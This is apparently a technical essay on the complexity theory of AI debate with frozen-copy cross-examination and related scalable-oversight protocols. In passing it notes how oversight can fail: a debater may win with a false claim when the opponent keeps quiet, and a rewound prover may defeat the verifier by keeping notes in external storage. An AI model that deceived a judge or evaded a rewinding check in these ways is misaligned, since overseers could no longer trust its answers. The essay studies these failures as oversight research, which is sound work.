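This is the definition of a satisfiable formula. Without the freeze, Alice would hear j before she gave any values, and she would win whenever

for every j, there are three values that make clause j true.

That condition holds for every formula, so the judge would learn nothing from the same debate. The smallest example has one variable v and two clauses, "v" and "not v". A live Alice answers 1 if Bob names "v" and 0 if he names "not v". But her frozen copy has to give the same answer for both, so Bob names the clause that this answer violates.

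The result covers all of NEXP because Succinct 3SAT is complete for that class. A problem is complete for NEXP if it belongs to NEXP and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every other NEXP problem into it without changing the answer. The judge can do that translation before the debate starts.

The judge still has little work to do. With 300-bit labels, there are 2<sup>301</sup> ways to choose a variable and decide whether to negate it, so there are at most 2<sup>903</sup> different clauses. Bob can therefore identify a clause in at most 903 bits, and the copies' answers add three. As in written cross-examination, the judge receives a pointer plus three bits, but here nobody has written the table that the pointer refers to. A 300-bit label has at most 91 decimal digits, so the question to the copy would also fit the 200-character limit of 2020.

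The proof doesn't need the coin flips or the algebraic encoding that the verifier used with separated provers, because Bob can point out a false clause if there is one. When Alice wins, the judge has seen only one clause hold, which by itself is almost no evidence about a formula with 2<sup>900</sup> clauses. It is good evidence only if Bob would have named a false clause had there been one. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) builds this condition into its definition of a training method reaching a complexity class, which requires that the human can trust the answer if the model plays optimally, but not that the human can verify it.

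### A chain with one break

A chain of 1,024 variables, v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>1024</sub>, shows the difference Bob makes. The first must be 0, the last must be 1, and each must equal its neighbour. That makes 1,025 constraints, two for the ends and 1,023 for the links between neighbours. They cannot all hold, because a chain that starts at 0 and never changes cannot end at 1.

Alice claims that they can. Her best table breaks only one constraint, for instance by giving 0 for v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>600</sub> and 1 for v<sub>601</sub> to v<sub>1024</sub>. A judge who checks one constraint at random finds the break with probability 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. Checking twenty different constraints raises this to just under 2%, and the judge would have to check about half the chain to have an even chance.

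Bob says "v<sub>600</sub> = v<sub>601</sub>". The judge asks one copy for v<sub>600</sub> and another for v<sub>601</sub>, gets 0 and 1, and rules against Alice. Her copies' answers could have broken a different link instead, but they had to break at least one, and Bob would have named it.

The judge must ask a different copy about each of the two variables, so that Alice's answers form a single assignment. If one copy were asked for both v<sub>600</sub> and v<sub>601</sub>, it could answer "0 and 0", while another copy, asked for v<sub>601</sub> and v<sub>602</sub>, could answer "1 and 1". Both copies would be deterministic, with their answers fixed before the debate began. But their table would have an entry for each pair of variables instead of one for each variable, so v<sub>601</sub> could have a different value in each pair.

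In Succinct 3SAT form, each equality u = w in the chain becomes two clauses, "u or not w" and "not u or w", with a literal repeated where a clause needs a third. This gives 2,048 clauses, so Bob can name any of them with 11 bits. A chain of this size would fit in a written transcript. A chain with 2<sup>300</sup> variables would not, and a random check would almost certainly miss the break, but Bob would still need only about 300 bits to point to it.

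### The Turing-machine argument of 2020

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the gain in power with the long computation whose states Alice could describe only loosely, so that Bob could not tell which half to attack. They modelled it as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a short list of rules. This one runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and its state at any moment includes the whole tape.

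With frozen copies, Bob can ask Alice, as she was at the start of the debate, for any bit of the state at any step k. Barnes and colleagues consider the case where she already has a definite value in mind for every bit of every state. They require only that a copy give this value more than half the time, which a deterministic copy does. Let S<sub>k</sub> be the state given by these answers for step k. Bob can now argue as if Alice had published every S<sub>k</sub>.

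Bob finds a faulty step by binary search. If the machine, started in state S<sub>i</sub> at step i, does not reach S<sub>j</sub> at step j, then at least one half of that stretch is also faulty, because two correct halves would make a correct whole. Bob challenges a faulty half, then a faulty half of that, until a single step is left. This takes n rounds for a computation of 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so 1,048,576 steps take 20 rounds.

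A computation with small numbers shows how the argument ends. A machine starts at 0 and adds 3 at each of eight steps, so it should finish at 24. Alice says 25. For steps 0 to 8, her copies would give

0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 19, 22, 25.

The value at step 4 is right, since four steps from 0 lead to 12. Four more steps should lead to 24, not 25, so Bob attacks the second half. Two steps from 12 should lead to 18, but the copies say 19 for step 6, so the error is between steps 4 and 6. The 15 at step 5 is right, so the error must be in the step from 15 to 19. The judge can see this from the last digits alone, because 5 plus 3 is 8, not 9.

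By this time Alice can see what Bob is trying to show, and she may change her story and say that the number at step 5 ended in 6, so that adding 3 gives 9 as required. Bob then asks a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for the last digit at step 5. The copy was frozen before she had a reason to say 6, so it answers 5, and Bob shows the judge the contradiction. In the real argument each number has exponentially many digits, but a single step of the machine changes so little that the judge still has to read only a few bits.

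If Bob knows every S<sub>k</sub>, he can skip the rounds of halving and point directly to where the table breaks a rule. What a cell contains at one step depends only on that cell and its two neighbours at the step before, so a fault in cell 500 at step 701 can be found by comparing that entry with cells 499, 500 and 501 at step 700. For a machine with 2<sup>20</sup> steps and 2<sup>20</sup> cells, the table has about a trillion entries, and Bob can name one with 40 bits. The game on formulas is the same game in another notation. Translating a computation into Succinct 3SAT turns every bit of every state into a variable and the machine's rules into clauses.

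### From a fixed computation to a guess

As it stands, the Turing-machine argument covers only EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The machine in the example follows fixed rules from a known start, so only one sequence of states is correct. EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in exponential time if it is given a proof, which may be exponentially long.

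To reach NEXP, one has to add the proof to the table. Let the starting tape hold the input, followed by an exponentially long string P, and let the machine check whether P proves the claim. The judge insists that the first cells match the input and that the final state accepts, but allows the cells of P to hold anything. The two directions then go as before:

- If a valid proof exists, Alice settles on one before the freeze point. Her copies give its bits for the cells of P and the true course of the computation for all later steps. Bob finds no broken rule.
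- If no valid proof exists, the copies still give some string for P. The machine would reject that string, so their table either ends in rejection or departs from the machine's rules at some step. Bob points to the final state or to the first departure.

In the EXP version, an honest Alice could recompute any entry from the input, so her copies would agree without planning. Once the table includes P, her copies must all use the same proof, just as honest provers must all use the same table.

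Debates about smaller computations do not need this extra step. The 2025 paper *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* compares debate's repeated splitting with the proof of Savitch's theorem, which implies that guessing does not enlarge PSPACE. That proof also splits a computation at its midpoint, and the midpoint state is small enough to write out in full, so any guesses made before that point can be discarded. However, Savitch's theorem is about memory, and it does not show that a machine limited to exponential time can solve the same problems without guessing.

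Hubinger's "AI safety via market making" describes a related method that handles deterministic exponential-time computations without a fixed table. One model predicts what a human will conclude, and another produces arguments meant to change the prediction. The human accepts an argument about a tape cell only if it derives the cell's contents from a few predictions about an earlier step. The starting tape is known, so correct predictions about it force correct predictions about the next step, and so on to the end. For a guessed proof, this chain of deductions has no starting point, because no earlier cells determine the proof's cells. A frozen copy supplies one by fixing the contents of those cells.

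### The proof behind the claim

Barnes and colleagues linked to a separate document, "Complexity theory of team games without secrets", instead of proving the NEXP result in their write-up. The title fits their model, in which the copies of one debater form a team and the opponent knows everything the team knows. In a comment on the write-up, a reader who found the document hard to parse asked for a more formal statement of the theorem using only standard terms from complexity theory.

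Later works mostly cite the result without proving it again. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues credited it to Barnes and Christiano and went on to prove theorems about debaters with limited computing power. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) mentions it in a parenthesis. Hubinger includes debate with cross-examination in his catalogue of training methods and links to the proof. He notes that all the entries are lower bounds, so a method might reach further than listed.

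The Succinct 3SAT proof and the step that adds a guessed proof to the Turing machine are therefore reconstructions from the published rules and standard facts about NEXP. The argument in the linked document may be different. The reconstruction is short enough to check by hand, and it proves that debate with frozen copies can settle every problem in NEXP if the copies are deterministic and Bob knows their answers. The 2020 rules, however, let Bob repeat a question ten times because the copies' answers might differ.

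## Does the result hold when the judge is a human?

The result holds with a human judge as long as Bob plays well. The proof by Succinct 3SAT doesn't depend on how the judge works, so it still applies when the judge is a person whose verdicts nobody can write as a formula. The proof of the older theorem about separated provers fails in that case, because its verifier has to turn every step of the check into a polynomial.

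### A judge with no formula

A polynomial-time algorithm is a poor model of someone who decides whether a summary is misleading or a contract is fair, so theorists model the judge in two parts. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use an ordinary algorithm that can ask a black box yes-or-no questions. The algorithm represents a set of instructions, and the black box represents human judgement. Li and colleagues use the same model but let the debaters question the black box too. A good protocol needs few of these questions, because people have limited time to answer them.

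A result relativises if it still holds when all parties have access to the same arbitrary black box. The proof that MIP equals NEXP does not relativise. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to compute a polynomial at a random point such as (7, 5). Suppose the polynomial contains a human judgement H about a two-bit question. The multilinear extension of H at that point is

24H(0,0) − 30H(0,1) − 28H(1,0) + 35H(1,1).

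The verifier cannot ask a person the question whose first bit is 7. To compute the total itself, it would need all four ordinary answers, and one wrong answer would change the total by at least 24. For a 100-bit question, it would need 2<sup>100</sup> answers. It could ask the provers for the total instead, but it could not check their answer.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that the theorem holds if the verifier can also query the extension of the black box directly. Fortnow likewise argues in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that the algebra is the part that fails to relativise. The other half of the argument, which replaces separated provers with a fixed table, works with any black box.

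### One missing string

In their work on separated provers, Fortnow and colleagues showed that no cleverer proof could do without polynomials. They constructed a black box for which some problem in co-NP, the class of problems whose no-answers have a short proof, has no multi-prover proof. The problem is whether the black box returns yes for every string of n bits. A single string for which it returns no proves that it doesn't. With a human judge as the black box, the question might be whether the judge would approve every possible message of a certain length.

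Take any verifier that runs for at most n<sup>i</sup> steps and consults a fixed table, which is equivalent to questioning separated provers. The construction defeats it as follows:

1. Choose n large enough that 2<sup>n</sup> is more than 2n<sup>i</sup>. The verifier can ask the black box at most n<sup>i</sup> questions in a run.
2. Let the box answer yes to all 2<sup>n</sup> strings, so that the claim is true. If no table convinces the verifier, completeness has already failed and the box can stay as it is.
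3. Otherwise, some table makes the verifier accept with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>. Since each run covers so few strings, there must be a string x that comes up in at most a fraction n<sup>i</sup>/2<sup>n</sup> of the runs, which is less than half.
4. Change the answer for x to no. The claim is now false, but every run that doesn't ask about x goes exactly as before. With the same table, the verifier still accepts with probability above 1/2 − 2<sup>−n</sup>, whereas soundness requires less than 2<sup>−n</sup>.

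If n is 100 and the verifier asks a million questions, the change lowers its probability of accepting by less than one in 10<sup>24</sup>. Fortnow and colleagues go through the infinite list of possible verifiers and make each one fail at a different string length, so a single black box defeats them all. Extra provers don't help, because they all want the verifier to accept and none will mention x. An exponential-time computer could try all 2<sup>n</sup> strings, so the problem is in NEXP. Since no verifier can solve it, MIP is smaller than NEXP for this black box.

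In a debate, Bob names x and the judge asks the black box one question.

### The judge answers one clause

The same thing happens in the frozen-copy game. Fortnow describes formulas whose clauses have the form

u or v or w or H(z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>k</sub>),

where the last term is the black box's answer to the question that the k variables spell out. Any of the four terms may be negated. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is complete for NP with the black box, and translating other problems into this form requires no questions to the box. The translation extends to the exponentially large formulas of Succinct 3SAT.

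Bob names a clause, as before. The judge asks fresh copies of Alice for the values of u, v, w and each z, then answers the question that the z's encode. If k is 100, this takes 103 questions to copies and one human judgement. The rest of the proof is unchanged, because it requires the judge to evaluate the clause Bob names but not a formula for how the judge does it.

With a black box, the result covers only NEXP machines whose questions to the box have polynomial length. An exponential-time machine has time to write an exponentially long question, which no judge could read. Fortnow warns that oracle results can depend on details like this limit on question length.

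Ordinary debate relativises for a similar reason. Every problem in PSPACE translates into a statement such as "there is an x<sub>1</sub> such that for every y<sub>1</sub> there is an x<sub>2</sub> …, and the formula φ is true". Alice chooses the x's, Bob chooses the y's, and the judge evaluates φ once, using their own judgement wherever φ requires it. If φ is an ordinary formula, a single prover can also prove any true statement of this kind to a verifier, but only through Shamir's theorem, which relies on the same polynomials.

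| Problems to settle | If the verifier's checks have a formula | If they include a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two untrusted provers who cannot communicate | Two competing debaters who can question frozen copies of each other |

In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving works, concluded from this comparison that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety (quoted in Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026).

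The results in the right-hand column depend on an assumption about Bob. The theorems in the left-hand column protect the verifier even if every prover lies, but debate requires the players to have exactly opposed interests and play optimally. If Bob overlooks x or has some reason to keep quiet about it, Alice wins with a false claim. Guan and colleagues object that debate in effect gives the verifier a powerful model on its side, even though oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted.

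### Is relativising necessary, and is it enough?

Fortnow's account of oracle results gives a reason not to treat the rule as a theorem. If a statement fails for some black box, certain proof techniques cannot establish it, but it can still be true when there is no black box, as MIP = NEXP is. Fortnow and colleagues built their box to defeat verifiers. Human judgement is less arbitrary, since people tend to give similar answers to similar questions, and a protocol might exploit that. The rule also doesn't apply where a program can do all the checking. For computations that already have interactive proofs, Chen and colleagues mention "self-proving models", which learn to give such a proof with each answer.

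Even so, the rule is a sensible default. A method that relativises works without a theory of how people judge, and nobody has a theory good enough to replace a judge with a polynomial. The hard problem in the 1988 construction is also less artificial than the black box. A contract with one unacceptable passage is hard to check for the same reason, since a reader who samples a few passages will probably miss it.

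But relativising is not sufficient. The shared black box can represent human intuition, including its mistakes, because the proof works for any answers the box might give, but it does not represent the machines' intuition. Alice might be good at predicting which chemical compounds are toxic without being able to break her prediction into steps a person could judge. Bob may lack this ability, and the judge cannot consult Alice's intuition. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving discuss extending their model of debate to such cases with a second oracle for the machine's intuition.

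The model also assumes that the human's answers are as fixed as those of Alice's copies. A real judge's answers can change with fatigue or with what the judge has just read. A developer can restore Alice to an earlier state but cannot do the same to the judge. The debaters must also be able to predict the judge accurately, because when a clause contains H, Alice has to know what the judge would say before she can choose a satisfying assignment.

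### Doing without Bob

Chen and colleagues doubt that two AI models will have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them will be truthful. They ask whether one untrusted prover could be enough when a computation includes questions to a human.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no succinct proof system, meaning one that takes little computation to verify, can handle all computations that query a random black box. This holds even if the system only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power. Intuitively, as Chen and colleagues explain, if the output depends on every one of a million answers from the black box, the verifier has to check all of them.

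They therefore assume that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. They also give the honest prover only polynomial time, so their protocols cover computations that a model could actually carry out, and make no attempt to reach NEXP. The simplest of their protocols for robust computations works like this:

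1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the human with its answer.
2. She sends a short cryptographic hash of the record, which prevents her from changing it later.
3. She proves that some record with this hash leads the computation to the claimed output. The answers are now just data, so standard methods suffice.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the human.

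If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The probability that a random sample of entries includes none of the wrong answers is at most (1 − ε)<sup>2/ε</sup>, which is below 14%, and repeating the procedure reduces it further. When ε is 1%, the human answers 200 questions per run, whether the computation contains ten thousand questions or ten million.

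This version relies on cryptography, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power but require more work from the verifier. These protocols need a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε if all the questions are known in advance. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a false answer can change what the prover is supposed to ask next, so the prover must commit to each level of questions separately. The number of human answers then grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

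Robustness is a demanding assumption. Chen and colleagues' motivating example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so a single changed answer can reverse the result. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. But if nine people check each of 1,000 passages, five wrong answers about the same passage still reverse the result, so the computation tolerates only four wrong answers in 9,000. The protocol would then ask people 4,500 questions, whereas having one person read each passage would take 1,000, and Bob would only have to point to the bad passage.

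The robustness assumption suits questions that depend on an overall tendency, such as whether most readers find a text fair. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Another of their protocols doesn't assume robustness and needs only one query, but its black box must itself be a low-degree polynomial, and a person can't be converted into one as a database can.

Guan and colleagues make the robust case more efficient with a method similar to the frozen copy. The prover prepares a long encoded record of the computation without sending it. Whenever the verifier wants to read an entry, it restores the prover to her state just after she settled the record and asks for that entry alone. As with a frozen copy, her answers form a fixed table, so the protocol needs no hash. They avoid cryptography partly because AI is bringing its unproven assumptions under increasing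 scrutiny. One such prover is as powerful as several separated ones when there is no black box, but with an arbitrary black box she faces the same missing-string problem.

They tested the method with a program in place of the human. The program guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation runs it on many random selections of pixels from one image and takes a majority vote. The result of the vote typically stays the same even if about 30% of the answers change. With 67 million selections, the verifier needed a median of 80 queries to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. That guarantee assumes that restoring the prover to an earlier state erases everything learned since. Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes in external storage that the verifier does not rewind.

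## Is NEXP the exact limit?

NEXP is the exact limit if the judge can question only the debater who makes the claim. If the judge can question both, the limit is probably higher, and how much higher depends on what each debater knows about the other's copies.

The proof using Succinct 3SAT gives only a lower bound. An upper bound would show that debate with frozen copies cannot decide any problem outside NEXP. Written debate has both bounds, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues could state their result about judges who read only a small part of the debate as an equation.

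Hubinger's list in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks training methods by the largest complexity class that someone has proved they reach: P for imitating a human, PSPACE for ordinary debate, EXP for market making, and NEXP for debate with cross-examination. He was right to warn that the proofs give "only lower bounds rather than upper bounds", because he soon moved three methods from PSPACE up to EXP, including recursive reward modelling, in which models help people evaluate other models. Later mentions of the NEXP result are less careful. The parenthesis in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* reads "can be extended to NEXP if you include cross-examination", which could mean either bound, and some summaries write the result with an equals sign.

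### Questioning only Alice

The upper bound follows from the size of Alice's strategy. Suppose that her copies are deterministic, that the transcript has at most L bits, and that a question to a copy has at most q bits. Her strategy has to specify her next move after every possible transcript, and her copies' answer for every combination of a freeze point and a question. There are fewer than 2<sup>L+q+2</sup> such combinations, so the whole strategy fits in an exponentially long table. A nondeterministic machine can then decide who wins:

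1. It guesses Alice's complete strategy.
2. It goes through every sequence of moves that Bob could make, of which there are at most 2<sup>L</sup>.
3. For each sequence, it looks up Alice's moves and her copies' answers in the guessed strategy, and runs the judge on the result.
4. It accepts if Alice wins every time.

The game can decide only problems in NEXP, because a nondeterministic machine can guess the debater's strategy and check it by running the debates, all in exponential time. With a 10-bit transcript and 5-bit questions that have one-bit answers, the machine guesses at most 67,551 bits and runs at most 1,024 debates. Adding freeze points doesn't change the limit, because the guessed strategy already covers all of them.

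This argument depends on the limit on the length of questions. The methods at the top of Hubinger's list reach R, the class of all problems that a computer can decide given enough time. In those methods, the models can pass the human a pointer to a text of any length, and a table with entries for unlimited texts would be too long for the machine to guess.

The one-sided game also has an older form in logic. Peterson and Reif (1979), in *Multiple-person alternation*, extended a standard machine model of two-player games to teams whose members lack some of the information. *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001), by Peterson, Reif and Azhar, introduced a matching kind of formula, the dependency-quantified Boolean formula, which lists the variables that each y may depend on. The statement "for every bit x there is a bit y such that y = x" is true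 if y may depend on x. If the list for y is empty, the statement is false, because no single bit equals both 0 and 1. A live Alice is like the y that may depend on x, and a frozen copy is like the y that may not.

The debate about Succinct 3SAT translates directly. For every clause number j and all labels u, v and w, there must be a bit a that depends only on u, a bit b that depends only on v, and a bit c that depends only on w, such that:

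- if u, v and w are the variables of clause j, then a, b and c make the clause true;
- if two of the labels are equal, their bits are equal too.

No copy receives j, and the second condition makes all three copies use the same table. Deciding whether such a formula is true is NEXP-complete, whereas deciding this for ordinary quantified formulas is PSPACE-complete.

### A frozen copy as a player who forgets

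In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if she sometimes has to act without information that she had earlier. Alice and all her copies, if counted as a single player, have imperfect recall when a copy from round three answers a question in round ten. The copy doesn't know what happened after round three, although the player knew this in round nine.

Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, equivalently describe a forgetful player as a team whose members each remember everything they have seen but cannot tell one another. The paper excludes players who meet the same situation twice without noticing. That happens here when Bob asks several copies from the same freeze point the same question, but the repetition has no effect as long as the copies are deterministic. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs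 with Multiple Provers*, call imperfect recall a strong assumption because it makes provers with unlimited computing power "essentially act as oracles".

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, asked how the players' memory affects which questions a polynomial-time referee can settle. One player claims the answer is yes and the other claims it is no. The players talk only to the referee, who decides how much to pass on. Each player may pick a complete deterministic strategy at random before play starts and then follow it. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys the results, including a later one by Feige and Kilian on players who remember everything.

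| Alice, who claims "yes" | Bob, who claims "no" | Problems the game settles |
|---|---|---|
| Sees and remembers everything | Sees and remembers everything | PSPACE |
| Remembers, but does not see everything | Remembers, but does not see everything | EXP |
| Forgets | Remembers | NEXP |
| Remembers | Forgets | coNEXP |
| Forgets | Forgets | Only partly settled |

The third row is a published equality with NEXP, 25 years older than the claim about AI debate. It is stronger than the proof by Succinct 3SAT in one respect, because Bob does not know which strategy Alice has drawn. Feigenbaum and her co-authors proved the equality both for a referee with whom Alice wins with probability at least 2/3 when the claim is true and at most 1/3 when it is false, and for one with whom these probabilities only need to fall on different sides of 1/2.

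Hiding messages from Alice is not enough to reach NEXP if she remembers the messages she sees. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz let Bob hide some or all of his messages from her, and found that a polynomial-time judge who only reads the debate can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the judge flips no coins, this is because a computer can backtrack through the messages Alice sees, as in ordinary debate, and at the end of each visible transcript try everything Bob might have hidden.

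The copies must also be separated. Suppose the judge sends one bit to each of two copies, and they pass if their answers differ when both bits are 1 and match otherwise. No fixed table of answers passes every time, because the three matching cases force all the answers to be equal, and then the fourth case fails. But one can describe a pair of copies that always passes, even though each copy's answer, taken alone, is a fair coin toss whatever the judge asks. Such a pair is called no-signalling, because neither copy's answers reveal anything about the other's question. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) proved that if two competing pairs may use any no-signalling strategy and each member answers one question, the game can decide only problems in PSPACE. A statistical test that finds no leak between copies therefore does not show that their answers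 come from a table. Running them in isolation does, because two isolated ordinary programs cannot pass every time in the example above.

### Questioning both debaters

Barnes and colleagues' published rules let either debater cross-examine the other, so debate can also decide problems in coNEXP. These are the problems whose no-answers have an exponentially long proof that a computer can check in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a formula described by a small circuit has no satisfying assignment.

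If Alice says there is none and Bob says there is one, the earlier proof works with the roles exchanged. The judge questions copies of Bob, and Alice names the clause.

A game in which the judge may question either debater can therefore decide every problem in NEXP and coNEXP, provided that each examiner knows the table under examination. If it decided exactly the problems in NEXP, then coNEXP would lie inside NEXP and NEXP would be closed under complement, meaning that swapping the yes and no answers of any problem in NEXP would give another problem in NEXP. Nobody has proved this, and Chen, McCauley and Singh report that it is widely believed to be false.

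For a single formula, the judge learns nothing new from the exchange, because the judge already knows the formula is unsatisfiable once Alice loses a debate about whether it has a satisfying assignment. The larger class comes from letting the judge question whichever debater says the huge object exists.

Chen, McCauley and Singh draw a similar conclusion about provers who want to be paid. Suppose the provers receive 1/2 for answering "no", and for answering "yes" they receive 1 if they then pass a multi-prover check and 0 if they fail. They will say "yes" only if they expect to pass, so the verifier can believe either answer. With such payments, the verifier can decide every problem in NEXP and every problem in coNEXP, which ordinary multi-prover proofs cannot do unless the two classes are equal.

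Problems that mix the two kinds of claim go further still. EXP<sup>NP</sup> is the class of problems that an exponential-time computer can solve if a black box answers its questions about NP problems, including exponentially long ones. It contains both NEXP and coNEXP. Gutoski gives the published bounds for two competing teams, which he credits to Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, the only earlier authors he knew to have studied such games:

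EXP<sup>NP</sup> ⊆ games in which both sides forget ⊆ Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>EXP</sup> ∩ Π<sub>2</sub><sup>EXP</sup>.

A problem is in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>EXP</sup> if the answer is yes exactly when there is an exponentially long string x that passes an exponential-time check with every exponentially long string y. It is in Π<sub>2</sub><sup>EXP</sup> if the answer is yes exactly when every such x has some y with which it passes the check.

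The lower bound is plausible because a computation in EXP<sup>NP</sup> has only one correct sequence of steps. Both debaters can work it out, and an honest one can commit to it without knowing the other's table. If their final answers differ, the judge can search for a step where their records begin to differ. If that step is a query to the NP oracle, one debater must be claiming that a proof exists, and that debater's copies must supply it for a random check.

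A standard sampling argument gives the upper bound. Suppose that each of Bob's complete strategies is a table of N bits, so that he has 2<sup>N</sup> of them. If the claim is true, Alice has a random mixture of strategies that wins with probability at least 2/3 against each of Bob's. Draw 13N strategies from this mixture. The chance that they win no more than half the time, on average, against one particular strategy of Bob's is at most e<sup>−13N/18</sup>, which is less than 2<sup>−N</sup>. Some list of 13N strategies must therefore do better than half against all of Bob's strategies at once. If the claim is false, Bob has a mixture that holds any such list to 1/3, so at least one of his strategies does too. The claim is then true exactly when

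there is a list of Alice's strategies that wins more than half the time, on average, against every strategy of Bob's.

The list is only exponentially long, so the problem is in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>EXP</sup>. The same argument with the roles exchanged puts it in Π<sub>2</sub><sup>EXP</sup>.

### Knowing the opponent's table

These bounds apply to debaters who draw their strategies in private. In the proof using Succinct 3SAT, Bob instead knows Alice's table, and the limit depends on which debater knows the other's table.

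If Bob knows Alice's whole strategy but she knows nothing of his, the limit stays at NEXP even when she can question his copies. He can foresee all her questions and prepare the copies' answers, so it doesn't hurt him that they forget. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos prove a lemma of this kind for games without chance moves, building on earlier work by Hansen and colleagues. The guessing machine still works if it skips any sequence in which Bob's copies give different answers to the same question. The exchange of roles fails because Alice cannot tell which clause Bob's table violates.

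Each debater can also know the other's tables without circularity, if they know only the tables that the system has already frozen. For example, Alice might claim that, in a formula with two exponentially large sets of variables, she can set the first so that no setting of the second makes the formula true. The system freezes her with a table for the first set. Bob, who knows her table, chooses one for the second set, and the system freezes him. Alice, who knows his table, then names a clause that the two tables together make false, and the judge checks it with three questions to the frozen copies.

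The smallest case has one variable in each set and a formula that is true when a = b. If Bob knows a, he copies it and Alice's false claim fails. If he has to choose b without knowing a, Alice can pick a at random and win half the time.

*Complete Problems of Propositional Logic for the Exponential Hierarchy* (Lück, 2016) gives the complexity classes for sequences of quantified tables. It doesn't discuss debates, but the game above has exactly this form. If the two sides take turns choosing tables, k in total, starting with Alice, and the next side then names one short string, a polynomial-time check can decide exactly the problems at level k of the exponential hierarchy. One table gives NEXP, and two give NEXP<sup>NP</sup>, which equals Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>EXP</sup>. If the number of tables can grow polynomially with the input length, the class is AEXP(poly), which contains the whole hierarchy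 and lies inside EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

The guessing machine cannot handle the case where both debaters answer from copies, because Alice's second table may depend on the whole of Bob's first. To guess her strategy in advance, the machine would need a separate second table for each table Bob might choose, which is 2<sup>1024</sup> tables if his has 1,024 one-bit entries. When only Alice answers from copies, her later tables depend on Bob only through his short messages, so one exponentially long strategy covers every case.

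The 2020 rules let both debaters question copies from any earlier statement. The phrase "without secrets" in the title of the linked proof suggests that each debater also knows every table frozen so far. If so, those rules reach AEXP(poly), far above the NEXP that Barnes and Christiano claimed.

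## What changes when the copy samples its answers?

The NEXP proof assumed that copies of Alice from one freeze point always give the same answer to the same question, but language models usually don't. At each step, a model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Ten copies may therefore disagree even if Alice is honest. Debate can still reach NEXP with such copies, but the judge has to count how often they fail. The 2020 rule, which lets Bob ask about ten times and show one chosen answer, would also convict many honest debaters.

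### Drawing the whole table at once

If every copy samples its answer independently and no question is asked twice, the answers have the same probabilities as if an answer to every possible question had been sampled in advance and stored in a table. This is because the timing of an independent sample doesn't affect its probabilities. The equivalence fails if a question is repeated, since the table gives the same answer both times and a fresh sample may not. A verifier can avoid repeating questions by recording the answers it receives and reusing them.

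Cheating provers gain nothing from a random table if the verifier picks its questions with its own coin flips. With any fixed table, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the average over many tables is also below 2<sup>−n</sup>. Randomness even hurts the prover in the triangle game. Each corner is red or blue, and the two ends of every side must differ. If the copies choose each colour with a fair coin, they produce eight equally likely tables. Two of these give all the corners one colour and fail on every side, and the other six fail on one of the three sides. The verifier therefore catches the copies half the time, but it catches the best fixed table only a third of the time.

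Sampling errors are a bigger problem for honest provers. When Fortnow and colleagues replaced the table with separated provers, their verifier put each question to n provers and rejected the claim unless all n agreed. With 20 questions and 20 provers for each, honest provers who err 1% of the time would complete fewer than 2% of runs without an error. The verifier could accept a large majority instead, but it would need more provers per question to get the same protection.

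### A clause chosen before the draw

Bob points to one clause before the copies draw their answers. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, every table of answers makes some clause false, but Bob can't know which table the copies will draw. Take three variables u, v and w, and the eight clauses that come from "u or v or w" by negating any, all or none of them. Each assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false. If Alice's copies are deterministic, Bob names the clause their assignment makes false and wins. If they answer by flipping fair coins, any clause he names is false only one time in eight.

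Alice can't do better than this with independent copies, whatever the formula:

1. For each variable v, let A(v) be the value that her copies give more often. If there is a tie, let it be 0.
2. A is a fixed table, so it breaks at least one clause. Bob, who knows the copies' probabilities, names that clause.
3. Each of the three copies gives the value in A with probability at least 1/2. They draw independently, so all three do so with probability at least 1/8, and the clause is then false.

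If Bob repeats the check 20 times with fresh copies, at least one check fails with probability at least 1 − (7/8)<sup>20</sup>, or 93%. Because either value will do in an exact tie, rounding also covers ties, which the argument that Barnes and colleagues wrote out does not.

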